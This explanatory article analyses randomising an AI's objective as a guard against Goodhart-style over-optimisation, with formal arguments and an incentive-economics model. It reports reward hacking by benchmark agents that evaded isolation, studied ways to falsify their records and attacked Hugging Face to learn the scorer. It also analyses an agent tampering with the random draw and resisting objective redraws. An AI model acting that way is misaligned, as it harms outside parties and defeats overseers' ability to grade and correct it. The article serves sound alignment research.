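# Randomising an AI's objective to prevent over-optimisation

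## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Randomising an AI system's objective is a proposed safeguard against over-optimisation, the failure in which a system pursues one imperfect target so hard that the results get worse. An objective is the function that designers build or train a system to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores (rewards), the objective is the total reward. Designers would randomise the objective by adding noise to the rewards, redrawing the weights on its components, or replacing the whole target from time to time. A system that cannot predict what will earn the top score should have less to gain from an extreme strategy that suits only one version of the objective. The idea seems to have no single founding text, but versions of it appear in machine learning, in the economics of incentives and in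 writing about how to measure performance.

Designers want such a safeguard because they can rarely write down what they want (the intended value, V). For a chatbot, V might be how helpful and accurate its answers are. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that people have to check an answer carefully to judge either quality. OpenAI therefore trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its predictions as the score. Such a score is a proxy, U, a measurable objective that stands in for V. Whatever produces the score is the grader, which can be a learned model of human preferences (a reward model), another language model acting as judge, a set of automatic tests or a person.

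A decent proxy U works at first, since most changes that raise it also raise the true goal V. Over-optimisation begins when the system pushes U past the point where V starts to fall. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The strong form is the reason to look for a safeguard, because a more capable optimiser then produces worse outcomes than a less capable one.

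Reward hacking, a narrower term, means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the intended task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a well-documented case from July 2026, in which agents (language models that work through many steps on their own with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents through a benchmark of hacking tasks. Three investigators spent six days there on behalf of METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded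 that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call often unreliable, so the details deserve some caution, but the agents under investigation plainly put a lot of work into the scorer.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

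- *Regressional* failure comes from plain error in the measure. Whoever selects the options with the highest U also selects the ones with lucky errors, just as a team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players and misses some better ones.
- *Extremal* failure occurs when a very high U lies outside the range in which designers saw U and V move together. A wind gauge that works in ordinary weather may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance.
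- *Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on U in a way that does not bring V along. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure and leaves learning where it was.
- *Adversarial* failure needs a second agent with goals of its own, which exploits the measure. The stock example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It can also be quite mild. Suppose U = V + X, where X is the error, and V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected V of an option that scores u is then u/2. An option that scores 6 is worth only about 3, but an option that scores 8 is worth about 4 and is still the better pick. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest form to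 beat, since a designer who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them with Bayes' rule.

The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptionally good option, so pushing U higher mostly increases the error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* proves that, for U = V + X, optimising U fails when the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than the tail of V, and does not fail when the tail of X is light enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that whether the weak or the strong law holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that V and X are unlikely to be independent, because the usual worry about a proxy is that it behaves differently in different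 domains. The objection seems right, at least for extremal failure, where the size of the error depends on where the optimisation leads. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation that does not assume independence.

Extremal failure is also harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolation, because typical outputs avoid the problem but hard optimisation produces atypical ones. The problem can appear suddenly as a system grows more powerful, so good behaviour from a weaker version is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

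*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal kind in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length itself, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper set adversarial failure aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and it warned that its results might break down once models became strong enough. METR's account of July 2026 suggests that some models are now strong enough, since the agents it describes extensively researched the scorer and ways to falsify their own records.

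### Unpredictability as a remedy

The intuition behind randomising is that many exploits are specific to one grader. A trick that fools one grader usually depends on a particular feature of it, so a different grader may not reward the trick.

Suppose a system can submit an honest answer that scores 6 with any grader, or a trick answer that scores 10 with grader A and 0 with grader B. If A always grades, the trick scores higher. If the designers toss a fair coin to choose the grader after the answer is in, the trick averages 5 and the honest answer does better. This works because the trick exploits a separate flaw, meaning an error that only one grader makes. If both graders made the same error (a shared flaw), the trick would score 10 every time and the coin toss would change nothing. The toss would also change little if the system learned the result before answering, since it could submit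 the trick whenever A came up. Randomising also fails if the exploit is large enough, since a trick that scores 14 with A and 0 with B averages 7, which still beats the honest answer.

Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of adversarial failure also depends on who moves first. A regulator chooses a measure, and a second agent has an advantage because it sees that choice before deciding what to select for. The regulator can remove much of this advantage by choosing the measure at random after the agent has committed itself.

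Sohl-Dickstein gives the fullest statement of the intuition for machine learning in a November 2022 essay on overfitting and Goodhart's law, published on *Jascha's blog*. Overfitting is a standard problem in training. A researcher who wants a program to label new pictures correctly cannot train it on that goal directly. Instead, the researcher trains it on a fixed collection of old pictures, using a mathematical stand-in for accuracy, so both the data and the objective are proxies. At first the proxy score and the accuracy on new pictures improve together. Later the proxy score keeps improving while the accuracy stalls, and with further training the accuracy often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this decline the strong version of Goodhart's law, and he expects it wherever people optimise a proxy efficiently, in schools and governments as much as in software.

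He concedes in a note that the match is imperfect, because overfitting strictly means that the proxy rises more than the goal, which can happen without the goal falling. He also points out that the optimiser's curse, the tendency to overestimate the top-scoring option, explains why the gap between U and V widens but not why V falls. The u/2 calculation above supports this, since the gap grows with the score while V keeps rising.

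If the analogy holds, remedies for overfitting might work against Goodhart's law in general. One of those he lists is to inject noise into the system. In machine learning this means random jitter in a model's inputs, parameters and internal state, and the unpredictability makes overfitting far more difficult. He then suggests some counterparts in society:

- Teachers could hold quizzes on unannounced dates, so that students study to understand the material and cram less.
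- Stock exchanges could process trades at slightly random times, with a standard deviation of about a second.
- Election officials could choose between voting systems at random on the day of the vote.
- Selective schools and employers could make offers by lottery, with better odds for higher-ranked candidates.

The lottery is the clearest example of how randomness weakens the incentive to game a measure. Sohl-Dickstein makes the chance of an offer proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. With k = 10, the tenth-ranked candidate has a weight of 1/20 and the eleventh a weight of 1/21, which is about 5% lower. Under an ordinary cut-off at ten places, dropping from tenth to eleventh turns a certain offer into a certain rejection, so candidates near the line have a strong reason to polish their applications in ways that don't reflect their ability.

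The essay gives fairly weak support for randomising an AI's objective, though. The machine-learning noise he describes is added to the inputs, parameters and internal state, not the objective, so its success against overfitting is at best indirect evidence about noise in the objective. The remedy he rates as most effective, stopping the training early, needs no randomness. His social examples are closer to the proposal, but he offers them as ideas and says he does not endorse them all.

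*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) deals with objectives more directly, since it is about the measures institutions use to judge and reward people. Four of its remedies for gaming are relevant to the proposal: secrecy, post hoc specification, randomisation and diversification.

Secrecy means hiding the measure from the people it scores. It works only if they understand the goal well enough to aim at it anyway, as students do when they know the subject of an exam but not the questions. People also infer the measure from the rewards they receive, so Manheim thinks a secret measure is most useful for a single round, after which the institution should change it. Post hoc specification means choosing the measure after everyone has acted. Full freedom to choose afterwards invites favouritism and corruption, so he suggests that the institution should only drop or reweight parts of a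 measure it has already announced.

With randomisation, the components can be public while the weights or the reward formula stay uncertain. Manheim expects this to make gaming harder and, on average, less rewarding. He acknowledges that the incentives fit the goal less well to the extent that the weights are chosen by chance rather than by a person with reasons. Diversification, finally, means using several measures so that less depends on any one of them. It provides the measures to which random weights can be applied, and he recommends combining the two. But extra measures help little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing students in more subjects, for instance, does nothing about students who cheat in tests, because cheating exploits a shared flaw.

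In his perspective piece, Manheim argues from cases in education, science and public policy, and does not estimate how much randomising reduces gaming or how much it worsens the objective's fit to the intended value. Economists have formal models of random incentive contracts, which are pay schemes whose weights the worker does not know when choosing how to work. Some of Manheim's other objections to randomness, such as perceived unfairness and lower motivation, concern human participants and may not apply to software. The loss of fit does apply, because a badly weighted objective describes the intended value badly whether a person or an AI pursues it.

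### Four questions that separate the versions

"Randomise the objective" can describe schemes with very different effects. Here, a draw means one random selection of the objective, its weights or its noise. Four questions distinguish most of these schemes.

Designers can randomise different parts of the objective. They can add noise, so that the system receives U + ε, where ε is a random number that averages zero. They can combine two measures, m₁ and m₂, into the objective w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂ and choose the weight w at random. Or they can pick the whole target at random from a list, as in the coin toss between graders A and B. Added noise need not favour any answer over any other, whereas changing the weights or the target can affect which answer scores best.

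The designers might draw the objective once, redraw it for each task, or redraw it for each reward. If they draw it only once, the objective is effectively fixed. Over thousands of training rewards, the system's behaviour adapts to it even if nobody discloses the draw, much as Manheim's participants work out a secret measure.

A system that sees the draw before it acts can tailor its behaviour to the result. With an unseen draw, which designers make or reveal only after the system acts, it has to pick something that does acceptably across the possibilities. Its choice then depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average reward, so it would take the trick worth 14 or 0 over a certain 6. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average in return for less variation, so it might well prefer the 6.

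If the system does one task and stops, the next draw is irrelevant to it. But a long-running system that expects a new objective next month might gather resources that would be useful under any objective, or try to prevent the redraw, since the next objective may place no value on what it has achieved so far.

The table sorts five simple examples.

| Example | What is random | When redrawn | Seen before acting? | Later draws expected? |
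|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers add a random number to each training reward | Noise | Every reward | No | No |
| Examiners draw the weights of two papers after a one-off exam | Weights | Once | No | No |
| One of several reward models, picked by lot, scores each batch of training answers | Whole target | Every batch | No | No |
| An assistant receives a randomly chosen goal with each task, and keeps no memory between tasks | Whole target | Every task | Yes | No |
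| Overseers give a long-running agent a new random goal each month, and tell it so in advance | Whole target | Every month | Yes | Yes |

The third example uses a reward-model ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, though most ensembles combine the models' scores instead of picking one model at random. The "No" in the last column for the two training examples is based on the assumption that a model in training has no information about how the training works, which may not be true of current models. The agents in the July 2026 incident were being evaluated, not trained, but they used a published paper about their benchmark to work out how they would be scored.

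### Neighbouring ideas

A system can be uncertain about its objective even if nothing about the objective is random. Some alignment proposals rely on this by having the system treat what people want as a fixed unknown, which it can learn about from what they say and do. If the objective instead depends on a random draw that the designers have not yet made, the system cannot learn the result from evidence.

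The agents that METR studied faced uncertainty that could in principle be reduced, because the scorer was a fixed piece of software and there was something to find out about it. They had worked out how to produce valid answers without doing the tasks, but they did not rely on this because they assumed that the scorer also checked how they had reached their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had built no such check and the simple cheat would have worked. Uncertainty about the scorer therefore deterred the simple cheat, but the agents did not give up on cheating. They put much of their effort into more ambitious schemes for fooling the scorer, and eventually attacked another company for clues about it. If designers instead draw the objective at random after the system has acted, there is no result to find out in advance. A capable system could still learn the odds, however, or interfere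 with the machinery that makes the draw.

Randomising actions, by contrast, keeps the objective fixed and known but leaves the choice among options partly to chance. Reinforcement learning systems commonly do this during training to try out unfamiliar options. A quantilizer does it for safety, picking at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the single best one. That makes it a soft maximiser, a system that usually picks high-scoring options but not always the highest. Sohl-Dickstein's admissions lottery also randomises actions if the school is treated as the system, because the school chooses at random from an unchanged ranking. A random choice limits how strongly the system optimises U even when U is known exactly, whereas a random objective has no such built-in limit, because the system can still maximise whatever objective it has observed or expects.

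Randomising the training environment changes the situations a system encounters but not how it is scored. Engineers who train robots in simulation may vary the friction and lighting so that the robot does not depend on the quirks of one simulator. The random jitter in inputs that Sohl-Dickstein borrows from machine learning is similar. It can stop a system from relying on accidental features of its training data, but it does not correct a flaw in the score. If a grader gives higher scores to long answers regardless of quality, training on a wider variety of questions will produce long answers to all of them.

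## Noise the agent cannot foresee

Adding unpredictable noise to an objective does not change what an agent should do if it maximises its average reward. This is the main theoretical objection to randomising, and the proof is short. Let U(a) be the score of plan a, let ε be a random number that averages zero whichever plan the agent picks, and let E[…] mean the average over draws. Then

E[U(a) + ε] = U(a) + E[ε] = U(a)

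so the plan with the highest score still has the highest average reward.

Random weights reduce to their average in the same way. If designers combine two measures using a random weight w, which averages w̄ and does not depend on the plan, then

E[w·m₁(a) + (1 − w)·m₂(a)] = w̄·m₁(a) + (1 − w̄)·m₂(a)

The right-hand side is an ordinary fixed objective, so the agent behaves as if the designers had announced the average weights and never varied them. Likewise, a fixed grader that awarded the mean of A's and B's scores would favour the honest answer just as much as the coin toss between them does. Averaging graders with different flaws can help, but choosing between them at random gives no further benefit.

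Suppose an agent has two honest plans, which score 5 and 8, and an exploit that scores 20 but is worthless to the designers. The designers add or subtract a fixed amount on the toss of a coin:

| Plan | Score | Reward with noise of ±10 | Reward with noise of ±1,000 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan 1 | 5 | 15 or −5 | 1,005 or −995 | 5 |
| Honest plan 2 | 8 | 18 or −2 | 1,008 or −992 | 8 |
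| Exploit | 20 | 30 or 10 | 1,020 or −980 | 20 |

If the designers toss a separate coin for each plan, then with noise of ±10 the second honest plan would beat the exploit by 18 to 10 a quarter of the time. But the agent has to choose before the toss, when the exploit has the highest expected score at either noise level.

Noise also does not fix whatever made the proxy go wrong. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The essay attributes the harm to a trade-off between the number of nails and their size. Once a factory has made all the improvements that have no downside, it can raise the count only by making the nails smaller. Adding a random number to the count would not change that trade-off.

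### Sequences of decisions

The argument extends to agents that act over many steps. Such an agent maximises its total reward, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let R be a randomly drawn reward function, R̄ its average, and Sₜ the situation at step t. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

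E[Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ R̄(Sₜ)]

Any policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best for R̄ is therefore also best for the random R. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this in a lemma adapted from a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. The proof assumes that the total reward is bounded and that the draw is independent of the agent's path. It covers a reward function that designers draw once, but the same calculation works for noise that they redraw at every step. The lemma also assumes that the agent chooses each action based only on its current situation, so the agent cannot infer a one-off draw from past rewards.

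The effect of averaging rewards can be seen in training. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained a small language-model-style network to output whole numbers under two opposed reward functions. One gave +1 if all the numbers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if they all had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other gave the same rewards with the signs reversed. The average reward for every output was therefore zero, and the network learned nothing from ordinary training.

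The network did learn once GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the averaging. Their method samples several answers and scores the set by its best member under each reward function. If there are m equally likely reward functions, each with a different right answer, the best policy gives each answer with probability 1/m. The random objective now affects behaviour because the best score in a set is not a simple average. But the method is meant to produce variety, and it looks like a poor safeguard against exploits. An answer that ranks first under only one reward function still gets a share of the output, even if it ranks first because of a flaw in that function.

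### Where the argument can fail

The proof assumes a risk-neutral agent, and risk aversion is the main exception. But a risk-averse agent would still choose the exploit in the table, because any agent that prefers more reward to less prefers 20 plus noise to 8 plus the same noise. Noise can deter a risk-averse agent from the exploit only if it makes the exploit's reward more variable than the honest plans' rewards.

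The noise must also average zero for every plan. If it averaged −15 for the exploit, the exploit would be worth 5 and the agent would choose the second honest plan. But to arrange that, designers would already need to know which plan was the exploit, and they could then subtract 15 points without any randomness.

The agent must also choose before it sees the noise. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which an agent chooses from scores that already include the errors. Five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent will probably pick one of the bad five, because at least one of their estimates is likely to be very high.

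Real systems only approximate a maximiser. A system that learns from noisy trials may take longer to find the exploit, but the noise also hides the difference between the honest plans. That difference is only 3 points, while the exploit leads by 12, so the exploit's advantage should be easier to detect.

### Tampering with the draw

The proof fails in a more worrying way if the agent can influence the draw. Suppose the designers multiply the score by 0 or 2 with equal chance. The multiplier averages 1, so the exploit still earns 20 points on average. Now suppose the agent can force the multiplier to 2 by giving up 3 points. It then gets 2 × 20 − 3 = 37 instead of 20, so it tampers with the draw, which it could not have done if the multiplier were fixed at 1.

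Tampering changes a plan's score from u to 2u − 3, so it raises the score whenever u is above 3. The honest plans gain 2 and 5 points from it and the exploit gains 17, so an agent that has already found an exploit also has the most to gain from tampering. The agent does not need to be sure that tampering will work. If an attempt uses 3 points and succeeds with probability p, the expected score with the exploit is 20 + 20p − 3, which is above 20 when p is above 15%.

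Larger noise gives the agent more reason to tamper with the random number generator. With added noise of ±10, an agent that gives up 3 points to force the favourable result gains 7 points on average. With noise of ±1,000 it gains 997, about fifty times what it gets from the exploit. If designers found that a little noise had no effect and added more, they would not change the agent's choice among plans, but they would make the generator by far the most valuable thing to attack.

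*Supervised Reward Inference* rules out tampering with the draw by assuming that the draw is independent of the agent's path. If the agent's actions can change the odds, there is no longer a single average reward function for it to maximise. Whether a real system would tamper depends on its access to the machinery that makes the draw and how well it understands that machinery. METR's account of agents that went to great lengths to study a scorer suggests that understanding may not be much of an obstacle. Designers could make the draw on a separate machine after the agent has finished, which would protect it if the agent really had no access. But the noise would then again have no effect on the agent's choice.

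### Uncertainty about a fixed goal

An agent can gain a lot by learning about a fixed goal. Suppose it can take a safe plan worth 8, or a bold plan worth 20 if its users approve of the result and −20 if they don't, and it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The bold plan averages 0, so the agent takes the safe one. If approval is a settled fact about the users, the agent can also ask them, then take the bold plan if they say yes and the safe plan if they say no. If asking takes 1 point off its score, this averages (20 + 8)/2 − 1 = 13. If the designers will instead toss a coin afterwards to decide between 20 and −20, asking is useless.

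Uncertainty about a fixed goal thus gives an agent a reason to pay attention to people, though Arbital argues that the reason may not last. In its example, programmers define human values through a formula about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about what the formula recommends. Later it scans a brain and finds that the formula, which the programmers got wrong, recommends feeding people heroin. Shouts of "stop!" then give it no new evidence about the formula. If the programmers instead chose a target that the AI could never identify, people's behaviour could not be strong evidence about that target, and the AI would be insensitive to the shouts from the start. Redrawn noise would have the same effect.

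If the agent cannot ask about its goal, uncertainty about a fixed goal averages out just as noise does. This problem arose in inverse reward design, a method for robots whose designers may have left something out of the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but never thought about lava.

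The robot considers many possible true reward functions. For each one, it calculates how well the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map would score. The model assumes that the probability of a designer writing a given reward is proportional to exp(β × that score), where β measures how good the designer is at the job. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward. The training map has no lava, so a reward function that punishes lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that does not, which leaves the robot unsure about lava in particular.

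That uncertainty has no effect on its own. Suppose a short cut across lava saves 2 points, and crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The lava's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in their appendix that planning this way would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". So they had the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward. In the worst case, the short cut is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so the robot goes round the lava.

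In *Lavaland*, a simulated grid world, a robot using this combination reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, where it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. The combination also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave conflicting readings. Both this robot and one that took the written reward literally did worse when a classifier trained without lava had to label each cell first.

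A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things along with the bad. Its choices also depend on where the designers set zero. If they set the features of one action to zero, the robot will choose that action unless the alternative is better under every reward function in the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for zero and got the best results with the average features from the training map, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

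Later work has tried other kinds of caution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares using the worst of 100 sampled rewards with penalising variance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows with a two-action problem that a worst-case planner may have reason to randomise its own actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 under the first of two possible reward functions and 0 under the second, and the other action does the reverse. Either action alone could earn 0, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average of 1/2 under both functions.

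### Armstrong's case for expected utility

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that an agent can be cautious without any special aversion to risk. It can maximise expected utility, the average of how good the outcomes are, provided its designers put everything they know into the calculation.

In his model, people care about 105 variables. The agent knows 5 of them, and knows that the other 100 are somewhere in a list of 1,000. It has 1,000 units to invest. Returns diminish, with each variable rising to roughly the square root of the units invested in it, so 200 units raise a variable to about 14. An agent that maximises only the 5 known variables over-optimises by putting 200 units into each and nothing into the rest.

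If the agent instead maximises the expected average of all 105 variables, it spreads its budget. Each unknown variable has a 1 in 10 chance of mattering. With square-root returns, the best investment rises with the square of that chance, so a known variable gets 100 times as much as an unknown one. The known variables end up at about 8 and the unknown ones at about 0.8. The agent spreads its budget only because returns diminish. With constant returns, the whole budget would still go to the known variables, however unsure the agent was about the rest.

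Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables 40 times as hard to raise, and the agent almost entirely neglects them. He thinks this is still a bad result, because losing even one thing people care about could ruin an outcome. So he redefines utility as the lowest value among the 105 variables. With 40 of the harder variables, the chance that at least one of them matters is about 99%, so the agent has to raise all 105. He calls this much closer to what designers would want.

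This is compatible with the averaging argument. The agent still maximises one average function, which favours balanced plans because the functions that go into it do. The agent would behave the same way whether the designers drew the 100 variables at random after it had acted or gave it the average function from the start. Its caution comes from the shape of the utility function and the spread of possibilities, both of which the designers can specify without a random draw.

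*When Goodharting is optimal*, a follow-up from December 2019, shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on that shape. A robot should spend its time in one of two squares, and is 50.1% confident that it is the left one and 49.9% confident that it is the right one. With constant returns, the robot goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong defends this as the right policy, since someone who favoured the right square would have agreed to it before learning which was more probable. If each further turn in a square adds slightly less reward, the robot keeps returning to both.

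In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski objects that a mixture of imperfect objectives is just another imperfect objective. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, one of which is the true objective. A balanced plan scores 8 under all ten. A second plan scores 10 under nine of them and 0 under the true one, so it averages 9 and the agent chooses it. Demski calculates that the true objective needs more than half the total weight to guarantee that it has any influence on the choice. He also withdraws a claim from *Embedded Agency*, which he co-wrote, that Bayes' rule beats regressional failure, saying it does so only if the agent's assumptions about its errors are sound.

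Armstrong replied that the true objective can lose out this badly only if it is roughly linear. If neglecting something vital makes the second plan score −100 under the true objective, that plan's average falls to −1 and the balanced plan wins. The reply seems right, but the designers would need to know how steep the losses are. Demski also mentions multiplying the candidates' scores instead of adding them, so that a zero under any candidate gives the plan a total score of zero, though he expects that to have its own problems.

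Armstrong accepts that his argument has demanding conditions. The true objective must be among the candidates and not have too low a probability, and the candidates must share a common scale. He thinks the probability condition is probably the hardest to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple objectives and human values are not simple. The *AISC team report* doubts that an agent could form suitable beliefs in practice, because the actions that look best usually lie where designers have little data about the true value, so the agent has to rely on its prior assumptions.

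## Random weights and the risk-averse agent

Random weights make some plans riskier than others, so they can change a risk-averse agent's behaviour, unlike noise that affects every plan equally. An agent that works on only one of two measures scores high if that measure gets the high weight and low if it doesn't, while an agent that works on both scores about the same either way. A risk-averse agent therefore has a reason to spread its effort. This argument, from the economics of incentives, is the best-developed one that randomising an objective works.

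### From unseen exams to hospital targets

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1830 about exams for selecting civil servants. Bentham wanted to make it impossible for candidates to know which part of the subject the exam would cover, so that they would have to be equally good at every part.

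Bevan and Hood made a similar proposal in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. England's National Health Service scored its organisations on a published list of precisely defined indicators, and the organisations gamed them. Bevan and Hood wanted to "introduce more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". They compared this to an unseen exam, where a student's safest strategy is to study the whole syllabus. Their reasoning assumes that hospitals are risk-averse, since a hospital that cared only about its average score could still neglect an indicator that was unlikely to count.

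Ederer and colleagues also discuss the law school rankings of *U.S. News*, which published its weights: 40% for perceived quality, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' job placement and 15% for faculty resources. Some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise their median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figure. Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that hospital report cards in the United States encouraged hospitals to avoid sick patients and left patients worse off.

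These cases are good evidence that people game measures they know about, but they don't test random measures. Ederer and colleagues call the argument based on these cases incomplete, because risk-averse people dislike uncertain pay and employers have to compensate them for it. Their model weighs that cost against the benefit of randomising.

### Two tasks and a coin toss

In the model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) to do two tasks. The employer cannot observe effort directly. It sees two measures, m₁ and m₂, each equal to the effort on one task plus a random error. The worker finds one task easier than the other, and only the worker knows which. If task 1 is the easier one, efforts of e₁ and e₂ cost the worker

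½(e₁ + λe₂)²

where λ is the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one. There is an equally likely type of worker for whom task 2 is easier, with the same cost function but the tasks swapped.

The employer wants both tasks done, and its benefit is

(δ × smaller effort + larger effort)/(δ + 1)

If δ = 1, only the total effort matters. As δ grows, the benefit depends more on whichever task the worker neglects. Balanced effort is best for the worker and employer together when δ is greater than λ.

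If the worker knows that the employer pays the same rate for both tasks, it puts all its effort into the easier one, even if the difference in difficulty is tiny. The employer would have to pay λ times as much for the harder task to get any work on it, but does not know which task that is. Offering a choice of two pay rules, each with a higher rate for a different task, does not solve this. A worker who finds task 2 easier would pick the rule that pays more for task 2, not the one meant for it, and then ignore task 1. A linear pay rule adds a fixed amount to pay for each extra unit of measured performance. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear pay rules can get both types of worker to work on both tasks.

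So the employer commits itself to tossing a fair coin between two rules:

pay = salary + β(m₁ + k·m₂)

pay = salary + β(m₂ + k·m₁)

Here β sets the strength of the incentive, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, is the relative weight of the less favoured measure. When k = 0, the employer pays for only one task, and when k is close to 1, the two rules are almost the same. When the worker chooses its efforts, it knows the odds of each rule but not which one will apply.

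The worker's utility is −exp[−r(pay − cost of effort)], where r measures its risk aversion. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, and task 1 is the easier one, its best efforts satisfy

(1) e₁ + λe₂ = β(1 + k)/(λ + 1)

(2) exp[rβ(1 − k)(e₁ − e₂)] = (λ − k)/(1 − kλ)

Equation (1) gives the total effort, with effort on the harder task counted λ times. It does not contain r, so risk aversion does not affect that total. Equation (2) gives the gap between the two efforts, which shrinks as r rises.

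With β = 1 and k = 0, equation (2) simplifies to exp[r(e₁ − e₂)] = λ. A worker who has concentrated on task 1 earns less if the coin favours task 2, so an extra unit of pay would be worth more to the worker in that case. The left-hand side is how many times more it would be worth than if the coin favoured task 1. The worker moves effort to the harder task until this ratio equals λ, which is how burdensome effort on that task is relative to the other.

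If λ = 1.2, equation (1) gives e₁ + 1.2e₂ = 1/2.2, or about 0.455, and equation (2) gives a gap of about 0.182/r. The last column of the table shows the employer's benefit for δ = 3, before paying the worker.

| Risk aversion r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Employer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
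| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

As expected from the averaging argument, the coin toss does not get the risk-neutral worker to balance its effort. Until the worker's risk aversion, r, reaches about 0.4, it still ignores the harder task and only does slightly less of the easier one, which leaves the employer worse off.

The coin toss also makes the worker's division of effort much less sensitive to small differences between the tasks. Suppose the harder task takes 1% more effort. With known equal weights, the worker still puts all its effort into the easier task. With the coin toss and r = 1, its efforts are about 0.25 and 0.24.

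However, the two pay rules have to differ a lot. Equation (2) has no solution unless k is below 1/λ, which is about 0.83 here. Even at k = 0.5, most of the benefit is lost. If the employer sets β to 2/3, so that equation (1) gives the same total as before, a worker with r = 5 chooses efforts of about 0.39 and 0.05, instead of 0.23 and 0.19. Varying an objective's weights by only a few per cent would probably achieve nothing.

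### Conditions and costs

Ederer and colleagues prove that some known contract is better for the employer than the coin toss unless all three of these conditions hold:

- *Hidden information.* The worker has a preference between the tasks, and the employer does not know which it prefers. An employer that knew could simply pay more for the harder task.
- *Risk aversion.* The worker is risk-averse enough for the coin toss to make it work on both tasks.
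- *A need for balance.* The employer's need for balanced effort is stronger than the worker's preference between the tasks (δ > λ).

Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that the coin toss is better, because it also has drawbacks. The worker wants compensation for not knowing which rule will apply. In the example above, this compensation is small, about 0.004 when r = 1 and 0.0008 when r = 5. It falls as the worker becomes more risk-averse, because the toss makes less difference to a more balanced worker.

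With k = 0, pay depends on only one measure, so the employer also loses the accuracy that comes from errors in two measures partly cancelling out. If the errors are independent, the cost of the resulting risk in the example is about 2.4 times what it would be under known equal weights that induced the same total effort. A higher k reduces this cost but makes the effort less balanced.

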